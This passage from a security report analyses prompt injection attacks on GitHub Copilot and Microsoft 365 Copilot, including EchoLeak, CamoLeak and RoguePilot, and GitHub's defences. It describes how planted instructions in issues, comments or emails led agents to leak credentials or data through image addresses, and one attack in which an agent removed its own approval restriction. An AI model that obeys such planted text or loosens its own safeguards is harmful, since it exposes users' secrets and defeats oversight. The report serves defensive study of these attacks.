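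The most promising change is to how the sandbox handles Git and GitHub credentials. Commands receive placeholders, and a local proxy replaces them with the real credentials only in requests to approved sites. A command that prints its environment would reveal only the placeholders. The RoguePilot and Comment and Control attacks both stole real tokens, so using the same design in Codespaces and the coding agent would make such thefts much harder. A planted command could still misuse a credential through the proxy while the session lasts.

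The placeholders do not cover passwords stored in files. In Adversa's test, the stolen secrets were in `.env.prod`, which a sandboxed command could normally read and send out under the default settings. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, users can restrict network access by adding a permitted host, after which the sandbox blocks internet hosts that are not on the list.

By default, the sandbox also lets commands read developer-tool settings, including any package-registry tokens stored there. It is stricter about symbolic links: permission to use a folder does not automatically cover files outside the folder that its links point to, so a sandboxed command would be unable to use RoguePilot's trick.

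The coding agent has the strongest network limit by default. According to GitHub, Copilot code review has separate firewall settings, so restricting one does not necessarily restrict the other.

GitHub has run automatic security checks on the coding agent's code since October 2025. It extended these checks to other companies' agents in June 2026 and says they have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub does not say how many of those involved planted instructions, and many were probably ordinary programming mistakes.

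### GitHub's principles for agents

In November 2025, GitHub published six security principles for its agents. GitHub aims to:

- make all the context that an agent receives visible to people
- put agents behind a firewall
- limit their access to sensitive information
- prevent irreversible changes
- attribute actions to both the agent and the person who started it
- take context only from authorised users

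The limits on irreversible changes have held up best. In the published attacks, the coding agent never merged its own pull request. A person had to accept the backdoor that Trail of Bits planted.

GitHub has not fully achieved some of its other principles. Guan's hidden comment reached the agent five months later, and the agent could read four credentials. GitHub also accepts an issue written by a stranger once a maintainer assigns it, so the "authorised" person who starts the work may not be the person who wrote the instructions.

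Owners can also weaken the principles by giving a workflow more access than it needs. In *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, Cross (2026) describes the GitLost workflow as having permanent read access to every repository in the organisation, which few triage tasks need.

### Scanning customers' applications for injection flaws

GitHub has also begun to look for prompt injection flaws in its customers' software. In July, GitHub (2026) added a check for system prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript to CodeQL, its tool for analysing code without running it. CodeQL can trace text from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a dangerous use, in this case as part of a model's standing instructions.

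A broader feature, AI applications scanning, followed in October. GitHub says it looks for risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. It must be turned on separately from GitHub's general AI scan for pull requests.

The scanner checks customers' applications, not Copilot. It could warn a company that its customer-service bot passes strangers' messages to a model with access to private records. It does not remove hostile text from an issue before Copilot reads it, and a clean result does not show whether Copilot is safe to use on that project.

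### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Some of the risks in these cases also exist outside developer tools. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats.

The attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions planted in the email. Copilot then put private data in an image address, and the browser sent the data out when it requested the image. The request went through a Microsoft service that the page's content security policy trusted.

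CamoLeak worked in much the same way, but used a pull request instead of the email and GitHub's image proxy instead of the Microsoft service. EchoLeak has a severity score of 9.3 and CamoLeak 9.6. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, more than twice as long as GitHub took to fix CamoLeak.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It still issued CVE-2025-32711 and said that no customers were affected. GitHub could also have issued a CVE for CamoLeak.

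### What the developer-tool cases add

EchoLeak could expose data, whereas several of the GitHub Copilot attacks could also run an attacker's program. Hostile projects could run code on a developer's machine long before Copilot, and Workspace Trust exists because of that risk. Copilot adds a route from ordinary text to a command. A developer working in their own trusted project can ask Copilot about a stranger's issue and end up running that stranger's code.

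EchoLeak also has no equivalent to the auto-approve attack, in which the agent removed one of its own restrictions. This may be possible for an assistant that can edit its own settings, but not for one that only retrieves documents.

The possible harm to other people's software is serious, but the researchers demonstrated only some of the steps that would lead to it. Nisimi obtained a token that could change a repository but did not use it to publish malicious code. Trail of Bits ran its backdoor only in a test application. The remaining steps are routine for anyone with write access, though a required second reviewer could still block them. EchoLeak would have directly harmed only the company whose data leaked.

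Delivery through public repositories adds less risk than it first seems to, because anyone can also send a malicious email. A public issue can reach several maintainers and stay online for months, and an attacker can study the project beforehand. But defenders can search public content for planted text on a scale that isn't possible with private email, as Nakibly and Babo did with 143 million items.

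### Evidence of attacks on real victims

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an attacker has used any of the exploits in the table against a real Copilot user. The known leaks and infections took place on researchers' own accounts and machines.

The evidence about attacks using the editor flaws is mostly limited to what Microsoft knew when it published each flaw. Microsoft last updated the CVE record for the auto-approve attack in February 2026, but the record still contains CISA's first assessment from August 2025, so it doesn't rule out later attacks.

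People have tried related methods. Microsoft saw attempts against AI workflows in public repositories, and one of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected was in the repository for GitHub's Copilot SDK. Neither source reports a successful attempt against a Copilot user.

Successful attacks could easily have gone unnoticed. CamoLeak would have looked like a browser loading images from GitHub, and adnanthekhan's method restored the original issue and removed the edit from its history. GitHub is best placed to search its records for such attacks, but it does not appear to have published results from any search for CamoLeak or RoguePilot.
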